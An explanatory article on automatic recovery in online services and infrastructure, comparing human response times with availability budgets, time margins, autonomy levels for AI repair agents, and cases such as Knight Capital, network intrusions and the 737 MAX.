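# Human response time and automatic recovery in automated infrastructure

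## What automated operations are and where people come in

Automated operations is the practice of running computer systems, communication networks and power grids with software that constantly changes them and often repairs them when something breaks. Engineers write this software, set its goals and step in when it fails. In computing, the practice developed in large online services, where parts break so often that no staff could handle each failure by hand.

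### Inside a large online service

A search engine or a web shop looks like one website to its users, but it runs on thousands of machines in data centres. Google's engineers, in describing their own set-up, use "machine" for the hardware and "server" for a program that does one job and can run on any machine. In a typical year, thousands of machines fail and thousands of hard disks break in a single cluster, which is one or more rows of machine racks.

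Each request passes through several servers. Google illustrates this with an imaginary service that finds every place where Shakespeare used a given word. A load balancer, which spreads requests over many copies of a server, sends the user to a frontend server with spare capacity. The frontend passes the word to a backend server, which fetches the answer from a database. The whole process takes a few hundred milliseconds. One copy of the backend can answer about 100 requests a second and the expected peak is 3,470, so 35 copies could handle that load. Google would run at least 37, because one copy may be down for an update when another fails. Automatic recovery depends on these spares, because software can move work to a healthy machine only if that machine has room for it.

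A control system continually rearranges all this. Google's system, Borg, finds machines that meet each job's stated needs, such as processor cores and memory, and avoids putting every copy on the same rack. If a copy malfunctions, Borg kills it and restarts it, possibly on another machine. Engineers also make changes, such as new versions and new settings. Google's *Introduction* to site reliability engineering, the company's name for this work, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes to a live system. The figure is in-house, with no published method. If it is close to right, there is as much reason to suspect the software that makes changes as the disks.

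Monitoring programs collect measurements from the servers, and Google sorts what they produce by how soon somebody has to act:

- An alert means that a person must act now.
- A ticket means that a person must act, but a few days' delay will do no damage.
- A log entry is there in case something else gives a person reason to look.

When a running system fails, at any hour, an alert goes to the on-call operator, the engineer whose turn it is to respond. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, teams typically agree that the operator will be ready to work on the system within 5 minutes for services that users depend on directly, and within 30 minutes for less urgent ones. The operator then works out what is wrong, calls in other teams if necessary, and often follows a runbook, a list of repair steps that colleagues wrote beforehand. Google estimates that a runbook makes repair about three times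 faster than improvising.

### The self-healing loop

In self-healing, or automatic recovery, software does the operator's job without waiting for a person. It runs in a loop, detecting a fault, diagnosing it, planning a repair, carrying it out and verifying the result.

Take a crashed database. Companies that rent databases from a cloud provider can pay for two copies, a primary that answers requests and a standby in a separate location that can take its place. Moving work from a component judged faulty to a healthy one is a failover, and at two large providers it goes roughly like this:

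1. *Detect.* A heartbeat system checks the primary every second, as Google Cloud's *About high availability* describes. Several missed heartbeats start a failover.
2. *Diagnose.* There is very little of this. AWS's *Failing over a Multi-AZ DB instance for Amazon RDS*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud business, lists the conditions that trigger a switch, among them an unhealthy host, a lost network connection, a storage failure and a database too busy to respond. The software matches a symptom to the list. It does not look for the cause.
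3. *Plan.* Only one repair is on offer, which is to promote the standby. Google Cloud blocks the failover if the standby is itself unresponsive.
4. *Act.* AWS changes the address record, so that the database's name now points to the standby. At Google Cloud the two copies share an address and the standby takes it over.
5. *Verify.* Software, or a person, confirms that the service works again.

The last step is easy to get wrong because some Java programs look up an address once and keep it until somebody restarts them. After a successful failover, such a program keeps trying to connect to the failed machine, so a check on the new database would pass while users still saw errors.

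AWS says a failover usually takes 60 to 120 seconds, or longer if large transactions are under way, and no administrator takes part. The database behind Google's advertising products provides a comparison with manual failover. In 2008 Google's engineers began moving it onto Borg, which often relocates a program once or twice a week. Each relocation of a primary required a failover, which took 30 to 90 minutes by hand. Google reports that this would have limited the service's availability to 99% at best, which was too low for the business. Each failover had to take less than 30 seconds, and the engineers saw no way to make a procedure involving a person that fast. In 2009 they finished a program, Decider, that met the limit in 95% of cases. These figures come from the people who built the system, but the difference is at least sixtyfold, so it would still be large even if the figures were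 optimistic. To make automatic failover work, the team also had to change every application that used the database so that it could tolerate short interruptions.

Other descriptions divide the loop into more stages. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) lists eight, adding triage after detection, approval before the repair and learning at the end. At the approval stage, a written policy determines whether a person must confirm the repair.

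### From autonomic computing to AI repair agents

IBM gave the name *autonomic computing* to the idea of computer systems that manage themselves. In March 2001 Paul Horn, the company's head of research, told an audience of engineers that complexity had become the industry's main obstacle, and IBM's autonomic computing manifesto repeated the argument that October. The name refers to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious thought. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), Kephart and Chess developed the analogy into a design. Administrators set high-level objectives, and each component has a manager program that monitors it, analyses the measurements, plans a response and carries it out, using a shared store of knowledge. The four aims were self-healing, self-configuration, self-optimisation and self-protection.

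IBM based its case partly on human error. In *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, a companion overview from the same year, Ganek and Corbi attributed about 40% of computer outages to operator mistakes. They blamed these mistakes on systems that had become too hard to understand and pressure to make decisions about problems in seconds, rather than on poor training.

Proposals at IBM called for handing control to software gradually. Kephart and Chess expected software first to gather information, then to advise, and to act on lower-level decisions only as the technology improved and people came to trust it. Ganek and Corbi divided this progression into five levels: basic, managed, predictive, adaptive and autonomic. At the predictive level, the system recommends actions, and staff approve and start them. At the adaptive level, the system acts by itself, and staff check whether the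 service still meets its agreed standards.

Irving Wladawsky-Berger, the IBM vice president who led the first project, said in November 2001 that technology had to manage itself, but that he did not mean "any far out AI project". For a long time, automated operations did not require one. Borg and Decider needed no language model, and Google says thousands of its machines enter service, fail and go to repair every day without any effort from its reliability engineers.

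The new development is AI repair agents, which are language models that use tools to investigate faults and propose or make repairs. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, says Google built one because services have grown too complex for fixed automation to cover fully and because AI coding tools may quadruple the number of changes engineers release. The fourfold increase is a target and a projection, so the second reason rests on a forecast. When Google's agent, AI Operator, receives an alert, it runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how experts handled similar incidents, and selects a repair. It then waits for a set period and investigates again if the alert has not cleared. The agent still follows IBM's loop, with a language model doing the analysis and planning. When it finds no cause, it passes its notes to a person.

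Similar products are on sale. In mid-2026, Eshun and colleagues compared eight of them using the vendors' own documents. They judged that Databricks and ServiceNow came closest to a complete loop, because each company also owns the surrounding systems that its agents need to read and change. The Databricks agent, then in preview, still applied a fix only after a user approved it. Monte Carlo, another of the eight, mainly detects and traces faults and leaves most repairs to people.

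### Rules, planners and agents

Much of the disagreement over self-healing is about how well engineers can predict what the software will do, which depends on how it chooses a repair.

Operators can know exactly what a fixed rule will do, such as "after several missed heartbeats, promote the standby", because they can read and test it. But the rule covers only failures that somebody thought of, and it rests on assumptions that can go out of date. Google once made a very large database faster by not using the first disk of each machine. A year later, an automated rule treated any machine with an unused first disk as empty and safe to wipe. The rule ran as written and wiped every machine in the cluster, but live copies elsewhere saved the data.

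Engineers give a planner the state they want and the limits to respect, and the software compares that state with the present one and computes the changes. Borg places programs this way, and a central controller calculates the best paths across Google's network. Planners can handle combinations of failures that nobody has listed. However, engineers don't know beforehand which changes a planner will make, and a mistake in the goal affects all of them. Kephart and Chess predicted that self-managing systems would greatly reduce human error but greatly magnify the consequences of any error people did make in specifying goals. They added that such errors would be very difficult to trace.

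A planner also works from a model of the system, and the model may leave out other repair software. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this goes wrong in data centres that train AI. A server develops two faults. The management software correctly diagnoses one and starts a repair, while the layer that schedules work starts its own repair for the other, and the two repairs conflict. The team, most of whom work at Meta, examined 72,550 repair tickets from four years on one platform and found that in 49% the fault had crossed from one layer to another, for instance from hardware into management software. This figure does not measure how often repairs conflict, which is probably much rarer.

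An AI repair agent can read material that rules and planners mostly cannot use, such as free-text logs, runbooks and notes from earlier incidents, so it can suggest a cause for a failure that no rule covers. Nobody can list its possible diagnoses in advance, and some will be wrong. Google's own paper describes a case in which AI Operator misread the cause and failed to fix the problem. Engineers can still decide in advance which actions the agent can take. Eshun and colleagues would send familiar failures to fixed rules and reserve the language model for incidents where the diagnosis depends on context.

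### Five levels of autonomy

Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade all of this on a scale from L0 to L4, according to which parts of the work people still do.

| Level | Investigates | Approves the repair | Carries it out | Manages repairs of several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Person | Software | Person |
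| L3, high | Software | Software, in well-defined cases | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software |

The paper's table assigns monitoring at L0 to software, but its text assigns it to people. At L4 the system plans its own sequence of actions, tries something else if the first repair fails, reverses any step that does harm, and keeps working on the incident until the service is stable. The paper treats the move from L2 to L3 as the critical one because from L3 on, the system makes changes without anyone approving them at the time.

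A level applies to a type of incident, so one system can have two levels. AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. The level depends on who approves the action, not on how sophisticated the software is. The AWS database failover follows a fixed list of steps, but it is at L3 because it runs without human approval. Companies accepted repairs without human approval years ago when they could write down the whole repair beforehand. With an AI repair agent at L3, they also accept repairs based on a diagnosis that nobody specified in advance.

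People can stay involved in two ways, one on each side of that critical step. Under human approval, as at L2, nothing changes until a person agrees. Under human supervision, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. L3 and L4 allow supervision but do not guarantee it. Google says only that people are "often notified" at L3, and someone who hears of a repair after it has finished can review it but cannot stop it.

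If a repair needs approval, the failure lasts at least until somebody answers. Google sees no sense in this for a well-understood failover, and compares it to making a person press a button labelled "Allow system to continue to run". Supervision avoids the wait, but the supervisor can stop a repair only if it lasts long enough for them to notice it, understand it and reach the stop button. The AWS failover usually finishes within two minutes, and an on-call operator who meets a five-minute target may not have opened a laptop by then. The operator can still help decide beforehand which repairs the software may make and under what conditions, and can sometimes undo a repair afterwards, though not if it has wiped the only copy of the data.

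## Working out how much time there is to act

Whether a person can handle a failure depends on how many minutes pass before it does unacceptable harm. For most online services, engineers start from an availability target, the share of time that the service is meant to work. They calculate the allowed downtime by multiplying the length of a period by the share of it in which the service may fail. An average month has 43,800 minutes, so a 99.99% target allows 0.01% of that, or 4 minutes 23 seconds.

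### What a target allows

| Availability target | Allowed failure per year | Per quarter | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.65 days | about 22 hours | about 7 hours |
| 99.9% | 8 h 46 min | 2 h 11 min | 43 min 48 s |
| 99.99% | 52 min 34 s | 13 min 8 s | 4 min 23 s |
| 99.999% | 5 min 15 s | 1 min 19 s | 26 s |

Google's *Availability Table* uses a 30-day month, so its monthly figures are slightly smaller, such as 43.2 minutes at 99.9%. With either month length, each extra nine divides the downtime allowance by ten. At 99.9%, an on-call operator who needs five minutes to start work has used about a ninth of the month's allowance. At 99.99%, the allowance runs out before the operator starts. *Humans aren’t fast enough for 4 9’s*, a post from incident.io, makes the same point. The company sells on-call software and so has a commercial interest in the argument, but the arithmetic is correct.

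The table assumes that the service fails completely, which a large service rarely does. Google's *Embracing Risk* therefore measures availability by failed requests instead of minutes. A service that receives 2.5 million requests a day and has a 99.99% daily target may fail 250 of them. If traffic is steady, a total outage uses up that allowance in less than nine seconds, while a fault that affects one request in a hundred takes more than 14 minutes. To work out how long the allowance will last, an operator can divide the time it would last in a total outage by the share of requests that are failing.

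### A budget for one service

A monthly allowance does not tell an operator how long any one outage may last, because a service has several outages a year and some of them start elsewhere. Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017), in *The Calculus of Service Availability*, worked through an example from Google's practice, with a target of 99.99%:

1. A year has 525,600 minutes, and 0.01% of that is 53 minutes.
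2. The service relies on five others, and it fails if any of them fails. Each of the five has a target of 99.999%, so together they may cause 26 minutes of failure a year.
3. That leaves 27 minutes for failures that start in the service itself.
4. The engineers expect four of these a year. One affects everybody. The other three each affect one of the service's five separate sections, or shards, and so a fifth of the users. The combined impact is 1 + (3 × 0.2) = 1.6 full outages.
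5. Dividing 27 minutes by 1.6 gives about 17 minutes per outage.

Monitoring has 2 of the 17 minutes to detect the failure and send an alert, and the on-call operator has another 5 to start investigating. That leaves the operator 10 minutes to find something that will help, do it and wait for it to work, because the 17 minutes run from the start of the malfunction until users have normal service again.

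Sharding affects this result more than response speed does. If all four failures affected every user, each could last only 6.75 minutes (27 ÷ 4). Detection and the operator's start together take seven minutes, so the operator would begin work just after that time had run out. Treynor and colleagues list three ways to improve availability: have fewer outages, make each one affect fewer users, or recover faster. They suggest that a team that cannot recover in 17 minutes should work on reducing the scope of its outages instead.

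The availability target matters even more. Under the same assumptions, including dependencies one nine better than the service, a 99.9% target allows each outage to last about 2 hours 45 minutes, which is plenty of time for a person to respond. A 99.999% target allows about 100 seconds, less than the 2 minutes set aside for detection alone. So for a service built like this one, 99.99% is about the strictest target that leaves time for a person to help with the repair.

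Even in the worked example, the ten minutes depend on averaging over a year. Google usually sets its targets by the quarter, and a quarter at 99.99% allows 13 minutes, so one total outage of 17 minutes would miss the target. *The Calculus of Service Availability* also warns that by the time a person comes online to start a failover, the service has probably exceeded its budget. This warning applies better to stricter targets and shorter periods than to the worked example, where the person still has ten minutes.

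### When the budget is not the deadline

An availability target is a business decision. Google estimates that for a service with $1 million in revenue, moving from 99.9% to 99.99% availability is worth $900, and so is not worth doing if it costs more. Nothing in particular happens to users in the eighteenth minute of an outage. Other failures, such as those that can collapse a power grid, do reach a point where the harm starts to grow by itself or becomes impossible to undo, and that point is the real deadline.

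Engineers may have to act long before the availability budget runs out. Google's engineers compare two faults in an app that stores people's contacts. In one, profile pictures sometimes fail to load. In the other, the app shows one user's private contacts to another. They would fix the first quickly with the service still running, but for the second they would take the whole service down while they looked for the cause, deliberately using availability budget to prevent further disclosures.

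#### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost control of the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. According to the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new code onto seven of the program's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function, which was still on the eighth server. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that counted how many shares an order had already traded and had not retested the old function. When customers' orders activated that function, it kept trading after the orders were complete.

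The program generated 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault. That rate is an average, since the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed them.

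An availability target would not have helped here. Forty-five minutes is less than the 53 minutes of downtime a year that a 99.99% target allows, and the program was running the whole time anyway.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The monitoring screen did not display limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. If the unwanted positions grew at an even rate, they passed $2 million in about a second, too fast for anyone to enforce the limit by hand. Staff searched for the fault while the orders continued. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when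 to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight also had a chance to fix the fault before it caused any of these losses. From 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the order program and the error. But Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

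#### Intruders

A network intrusion also leaves limited time to act, and how much depends on how fast the intruder moves. Security companies measure breakout time, which is how long an intruder with access to one system takes to move on to others. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. It called the average 65% faster than in 2024, which would make the 2024 average about 48 minutes. The figures are CrowdStrike's own, and it sells protection against such intrusions. Its announcement doesn't give the number of cases or how they were distributed around the average. The distribution matters because a defence that takes 29 minutes is too late for every intruder who is faster than average.

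Intruders can steal data before breakout, so responders may have to act sooner. In one intrusion that CrowdStrike reported, data theft began within four minutes of the first access. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that began stealing data less than five minutes after taking over an account. The group used the stolen identity to reach the data directly and did not need to spread to other machines. If detection took two minutes and the operator needed another five, as in Google's budget, the operator would start work after the theft had begun.

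### Counting what software does before someone stops it

When the software making the changes is itself at fault, a simple formula gives the scale of the problem:

**changes made = number of agents × changes per minute × minutes until stopped**

Suppose a company runs 200 AI agents, each making 2 changes a minute, and somebody stops them after 15 minutes. By then they have made 200 × 2 × 15 = 6,000 changes. If one in a hundred is wrong, a person checking one change a minute would need 100 hours to go through all 6,000 and find the 60 wrong ones.

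The formula counts changes but doesn't account for how much damage each one does. Knight's losses began with a single server that somebody forgot to update. The formula also assumes a steady pace, but software can start with a burst. CrowdStrike describes criminals who abused a company's access to a language model and sent nearly 200,000 requests in the first two minutes. Nobody can stop such a burst by hand before most of it has happened. A rate limit, which caps the number of changes in a given time, keeps the second factor in the formula down.

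Organisations seem to know least about the third factor, which includes the time to notice the problem, decide to stop the agents, find the control and wait for it to work. ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026) reports answers from more than 3,400 people who work in auditing, security and related fields. Asked how fast they could halt an AI system in a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% expected it to take longer. In 60 minutes, the 200 agents would make 24,000 changes. The poll recorded people's beliefs about AI systems in general. Any company can get better evidence by running a timed drill on its own agents.

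### Time margin

The time available means little until someone compares it with the time that the response takes. The difference is the time margin:

**time margin = time available before serious or irreversible harm − time the responder needs**

Nuclear engineers have worked with this quantity for years. A fire at the Browns Ferry power station in 1975 damaged the cables of both safety equipment and its backups, and US rules then required plants to keep the two apart. Some plants relied instead on staff to go and operate equipment by hand during a fire. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions in Response to Fire* (2007), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), set out how such a plant could show that its staff would have enough time.

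The analysis begins with the time available, which comes from the physics of the plant and the fire. A later guide, which the NRC produced with the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, divides the timeline into parts that apply just as well to a data centre:

- the delay between the start of the event and the first sign that reaches the operator
- the time to detect the problem, diagnose it and decide what to do
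- the time to carry out the response, including travel and fetching tools
- the total time from the start of the event until the response would no longer help

An action is feasible if the time left after a sign of the problem reaches the operator is longer than the time the operator needs to respond. If it is shorter, the analyst sets the action's probability of failure at 1 or leaves the action out of the safety case. In a data centre, the time needed includes waiting for the repair to take effect.

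The table below applies this to the cases above, comparing an operator who needs 15 minutes with an automatic response that needs 2. The operator's 15 minutes are the 7 in Google's budget plus an assumed 8 for diagnosis and repair. Two minutes is about the upper end of the usual range for a database failover at AWS.

| Case | Time available | Margin for the operator | Margin for the automatic response |
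|---|---|---|---|
| Outage in the 99.99% example | 17 min | +2 min | +15 min |
| Average breakout in 2025 | 29 min | +14 min | +27 min |
| Start of data theft in one intrusion | 4 min | −11 min | +2 min |
| Fastest breakout in 2025 | 27 s | −14 min 33 s | −1 min 33 s |

In the last row, even the automatic response is too late, and only measures in place before the intrusion can help. The operator's two spare minutes in the first row are also an unreliable margin, because an operator who needs 15 minutes on average will often need more than 17. The NRC calls an action reliable only if different crews can repeat it within the available time under varying conditions, and it asks for extra time to allow for slips, locked doors, stress and slow colleagues. It also asks analysts to collect a range of response times as well as the average, because a small error in the estimate can make the difference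 between a feasible action and an infeasible one.

The regulator expects a simple analysis when several hours are available. It warns that a yes-or-no assessment may not be possible when the task is complicated and there are tens of minutes at most. Most of the deadlines in this section are that short.

A team with a negative margin can switch to a faster responder or lengthen the time available. incident.io aims for systems that survive 15 to 30 minutes without help, for instance by switching to a second supplier. The operator then arrives in time to check what the software has done. The software only has to keep the service running until somebody understands the problem, which is easier than a full repair.

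### How reversible actions lengthen the margin

Operators also have more time to act when an action can be undone. Suppose automatic recovery wrongly deletes a disk's contents. If the deletion is final, an operator has to stop it before it happens. If the system keeps a copy for a week, the operator has up to a week to notice the mistake and restore the data. Users who need the data in the meantime still face an outage, so the copy gives the operator longer to prevent irreversible harm but doesn't change the availability budget.

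Fully reversible actions are less common than undo buttons suggest. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: somebody must have recorded that state in full, whoever is responsible for the undo must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. They sorted 536 tools that AI agents can use into five classes by how recoverable their effects are. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 went into the least recoverable class, which includes anything that sends content to outsiders.

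The team made these draft labels with AI assistance. When one author reviewed a sample, also with AI help, his ratings matched the draft in 75 of 148 cases, and most of his other ratings put the tool in a less recoverable class. The count also covers many kinds of tools and is not weighted by how often agents use each one, so it does not measure the share of infrastructure repairs that engineers can reverse.

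The team's experiments are more useful for estimating time because they show that the chance to undo something can expire. In one, an agent edited a file, another writer changed a different paragraph, and the experimenters then restored the saved copy. This undid the agent's edit but also erased the other writer's work. Merging the versions kept both changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but someone had to resolve overlapping changes. In a database, deleting a table that an agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The deadline for undoing a change in a busy system may therefore be the next time somebody writes to that system, even if the backup lasts for a week.

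Undoing an action within a system does not always reverse its effects outside it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reverting a file does not retract a software release, and that cancelling an agent's action does not remove data that somebody has already copied. It advises judging an undo by its consequences, and requiring more evidence and independent review before an action that nobody can repair. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also warns that rollback may be impossible after irreversible actions.

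Reviewing every action would take too long. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people cannot approve each step in a long chain of agent actions, and recommends placing human decisions according to risk and reversibility. During an outage, reviewing an irreversible step uses some of the 17 minutes available for the repair.

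## Measuring how long people take to respond

In the time-margin table, the operator needed 15 minutes, but more than half of that time was assumed. A team can measure it instead by timing six stages of the response: (1) the alert reaches the on-call operator, (2) the operator wakes up and logs in, (3) they work out what is wrong, (4) they choose a repair, (5) they carry it out, and (6) users feel the effect. If the team records only the total, it can't tell which stage is slow and so whether to improve its paging or its runbook.

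### A database failure at 3 a.m.

incident.io, the on-call vendor, goes through one such night in *Humans aren’t fast enough for 4 9’s*. A primary database can no longer write to its disk, and an operator has to promote the standby. The company made up the example to illustrate its argument. Sorted into the six stages, its timeline looks like this:

| Stage | What happens | Clock at the end | Time taken |
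|---|---|---|---|
| Alert delivered | Three readings in a row show the fault, and the on-call system pages the operator | 03:00:16 | 16 s |
| Awake and logged in | The operator acknowledges the page, opens a laptop and signs in | 03:01:16 | 60 s |
| Situation understood | The operator sees roughly what is wrong | 03:01:30 | 14 s |
| Repair chosen | The operator finds the runbook and reads it quickly | 03:03:15 | 105 s |
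| Repair carried out | The operator double-checks the command and the name of the database, then presses enter | 03:04:00 | 45 s |
| Effect felt | The standby takes over and the application reconnects | 03:04:35 | 35 s |

The total is 4 minutes 35 seconds. A 99.99% target allows 4 minutes 23 seconds of downtime a month, so the service misses it by 12 seconds even though the operator makes no mistakes. The four middle stages, which depend on the operator, take 224 of the 275 seconds. Software that promoted the standby as soon as the readings agreed would finish in about 50 seconds. If the operator read the runbook twice as fast, the service would just meet its target, with about 25 seconds left for all other failures that month.

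The author calls the timeline "quite idealistic", because few people go from sound asleep to signed in within a minute. Teams at Google commit to more cautious response times of 5 and 30 minutes in agreements with service owners. If responding takes 5 minutes instead of 60 seconds, the same failure lasts 8 minutes 35 seconds. If it takes 30 minutes, the failure lasts 33 minutes 35 seconds, which is still within a month's allowed downtime at 99.9% availability. Google gives no figures for how often its operators meet these response times.

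A team can shorten the second stage by changing its rota. Google prefers to split a team between two sites in different time zones, with at least six engineers at each, so that nobody has to work at night. Some teams also have a second operator who takes any page that the first one misses. This protects against a dead phone, but the failure continues while the system waits for the first operator to answer.

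### What studies of real failures have measured

Published response times start from different events, so a reader has to check the starting point before comparing them. *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, written by Microsoft Azure engineers and published by O'Reilly, measures detection time from when customers first feel the failure, even if no monitor noticed it. *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026), another Microsoft study, measures time to mitigate from detection. The choice of starting point changes the result by about 15 seconds in the 3 a.m. example, but can change it by hours when customers discover the failure.

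Most failures that researchers have studied closely took far longer than five minutes to mitigate. *Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020) analysed 30 incidents, half from interviews with engineers and half from published reports. Engineers mitigated four in minutes and 21 in hours, and the other five took a day or more. Engineers tend to remember dramatic failures and companies tend to publish them, so the sample is a poor guide to the typical page. The incidents do show some causes of delay. In one, a misconfigured notification tool delayed the alert by four hours. In another, the responders noticed a recent settings change but didn't pursue it because they couldn't see how it could have caused the failure. A second team recognised it as the cause hours later.

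The 3 a.m. operator needed 14 seconds for that stage because the fault was familiar and the alert identified it directly. None of the first alerts that Sillito and Kutomi studied was highly specific. Stress also makes quick diagnoses less reliable. Google's engineers describe a case in which the same alert arrives for the fourth time in a week. An outside system caused the first three, so the operator is tempted to assume the same cause again without checking.

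Microsoft has studied its own incidents on a much larger scale, though it mostly publishes ratios instead of minutes. The studies link faster mitigation to automatic detection and written guides.

Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Is Better Than Cure*, examined incidents from 2022 in more than 300 Microsoft services. Monitoring software detected 96.7% of them. Incidents that customers reported took about 10.7 times as long to detect (excluding the most extreme tenth of cases) and about 3.75 times as long to mitigate as those that monitors caught. Detection took longer because customers have to notice a problem and complain before anyone looks. The gap in mitigation is harder to interpret, because a failure that no monitor recognises may also be an unusual one that would have taken longer to repair anyway.

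Data on written guides are similarly hard to interpret. Unnikrishnan and colleagues found that engineers mitigated serious incidents about 2.3 times faster when a troubleshooting guide was linked to the incident. They give no sample size, and teams tend to write guides for failures they have seen before, which are easier to fix with or without a guide. They also measured this speedup for linked guides in general, not for the guides their own AI system wrote. Of the 26 engineers who rated the AI-written guides, 19% were satisfied overall.

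*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) offers stronger support for guides, since it examined what had gone wrong in each case. It used the reviews that engineers had written after 152 serious failures of Microsoft Teams. According to Satarin's slides of the same title (2023), about 30% of the incidents dragged on after engineers knew the cause, because of poor documents or procedures, slow deployment of the fix, and manual work. A complicated cause delayed only 7%. The researchers left out about 35% of incidents because nobody had completed a review, and in more than a quarter of those they kept, the reason for any delay was unclear. Microsoft's own account, *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps* (Wang, Bansal and colleagues), gives the result as 30% of the *delay*, a different quantity that the breakdown doesn't support.

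Engineers ended nearly 80% of the Teams incidents without fixing code or settings, most often by rolling back a recent change. Rollbacks were significantly faster than manual fixes. The operator's job during an outage is to stop the harm, and finding the defect can come later.

Experience with one kind of service may not carry over to a newer kind. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's generative AI services with its other cloud services, using incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. Failures of the AI services took 72% longer to mitigate on average, and people, rather than monitors, detected 38% of them, compared with 14% for the other services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may have narrowed since. Guides and automatic detection were also associated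 with faster mitigation in this study. Duration can easily mislead, since the least severe incidents took the longest because engineers left them open when they did little harm.

### Why averages mislead

Most failures end fairly quickly, but a few last much longer. Suppose a team has ten outages in a year, nine of 20 minutes and one of ten hours. The average is 78 minutes, which is not close to the length of any of them. If the long outage had happened a week later and been counted in the next year's figures, the average would have been 20 minutes, and the team would have appeared to recover about four times faster.

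The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) collects public reports of software failures. Slides on its 2021 report, hosted by USENIX, show this shape in real data, with durations bunched at the short end and a long tail. The slides also show similar data from three companies, with 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents, taken from Davidovič's Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE*. Davidovič used simulation to test whether a company could detect improvement from its average recovery time, and concluded that such averages are poorly suited to making decisions or following trends.

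A rough calculation shows why. Assume that the standard deviation of the durations is twice their mean, which is plausible with a long tail. A company buys a tool that shortens every incident by 10%, and compares 100 incidents before the purchase with 100 after it. As a share of the original mean, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

**2 × √((1 + 0.9²) ÷ 100) ≈ 0.27**

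The random error is nearly three times the size of the improvement. In more than a third of such comparisons, the average would go up even though the tool worked every time. To detect a 10% improvement reliably, the company would need about 2,900 incidents on each side of the comparison. The smallest of Davidovič's three companies had 103 incidents in 2019, so at that rate it would need about 28 years to collect enough for one side.

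De Vesine and Luck, two engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, add that managers who judge teams by average recovery time create perverse incentives. Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, thinks it is a mistake to give up on such data altogether, and ran simulations to find how many incidents a team needs to detect a change. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the number needed depends on the size of the change. Under the assumptions above, a team could detect the effect of a tool that halved every duration by comparing about 80 incidents with the tool and 80 without it.

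For the time margin, a team needs to know how often its operators will respond too late, which an average doesn't show. Rootly's *Incident response metrics*, a guide from another on-call vendor, recommends publishing the median and the 90th percentile beside the mean. The median is the typical response time. The 90th percentile, the time within which nine out of ten responses finish, is the more sensible figure to compare with a deadline. Where missing the deadline would do serious or permanent harm, the 95th or 99th is safer. Percentiles should come from total response times. Adding up the 90th percentiles of the six stages usually gives too long a time, because an operator who is slow to wake isn't necessarily slow to read.

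High percentiles need more data than most teams expect. With only 20 recorded responses, an estimate of the 95th percentile depends on the slowest one or two and is little more than a guess. Timed drills can provide more data. If an operator meets the deadline in all of 29 independent drills, the team can be 95% confident that at least nine in ten responses will be fast enough. To claim 19 in 20 with the same confidence, it needs 59 successes in 59 drills. Both figures assume that the drills resemble real failures. A drill held in the afternoon with advance warning doesn't show how quickly people respond at night or without warning.

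### How nuclear plants and aircraft makers count on people

ANSI/ANS-58.8, an American Nuclear Society standard, sets the minimum times that a nuclear plant's safety analysis must allow for operators to diagnose an event and act on it. If the plant would suffer damage sooner than that, the safety function has to start automatically. German designers followed a simpler rule, which required the plant to cope by itself for the first 30 minutes of an accident.

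These rules deliberately start from a cautious figure, because a designer who wants to avoid the cost of automation has a reason to assume that operators respond very quickly. A cloud team could do the same and assume that nothing a person does in the first ten minutes of an outage helps to fix it. In Google's worked example of 17 minutes per outage, the operator would then have seven minutes left to finish.

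Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known case of an overly optimistic assumption about response time. A program called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down when a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing relied on pilots to recognise and counter the movement, and US guidance allowed it to assume that they would react within about four seconds. MCAS activated wrongly and repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

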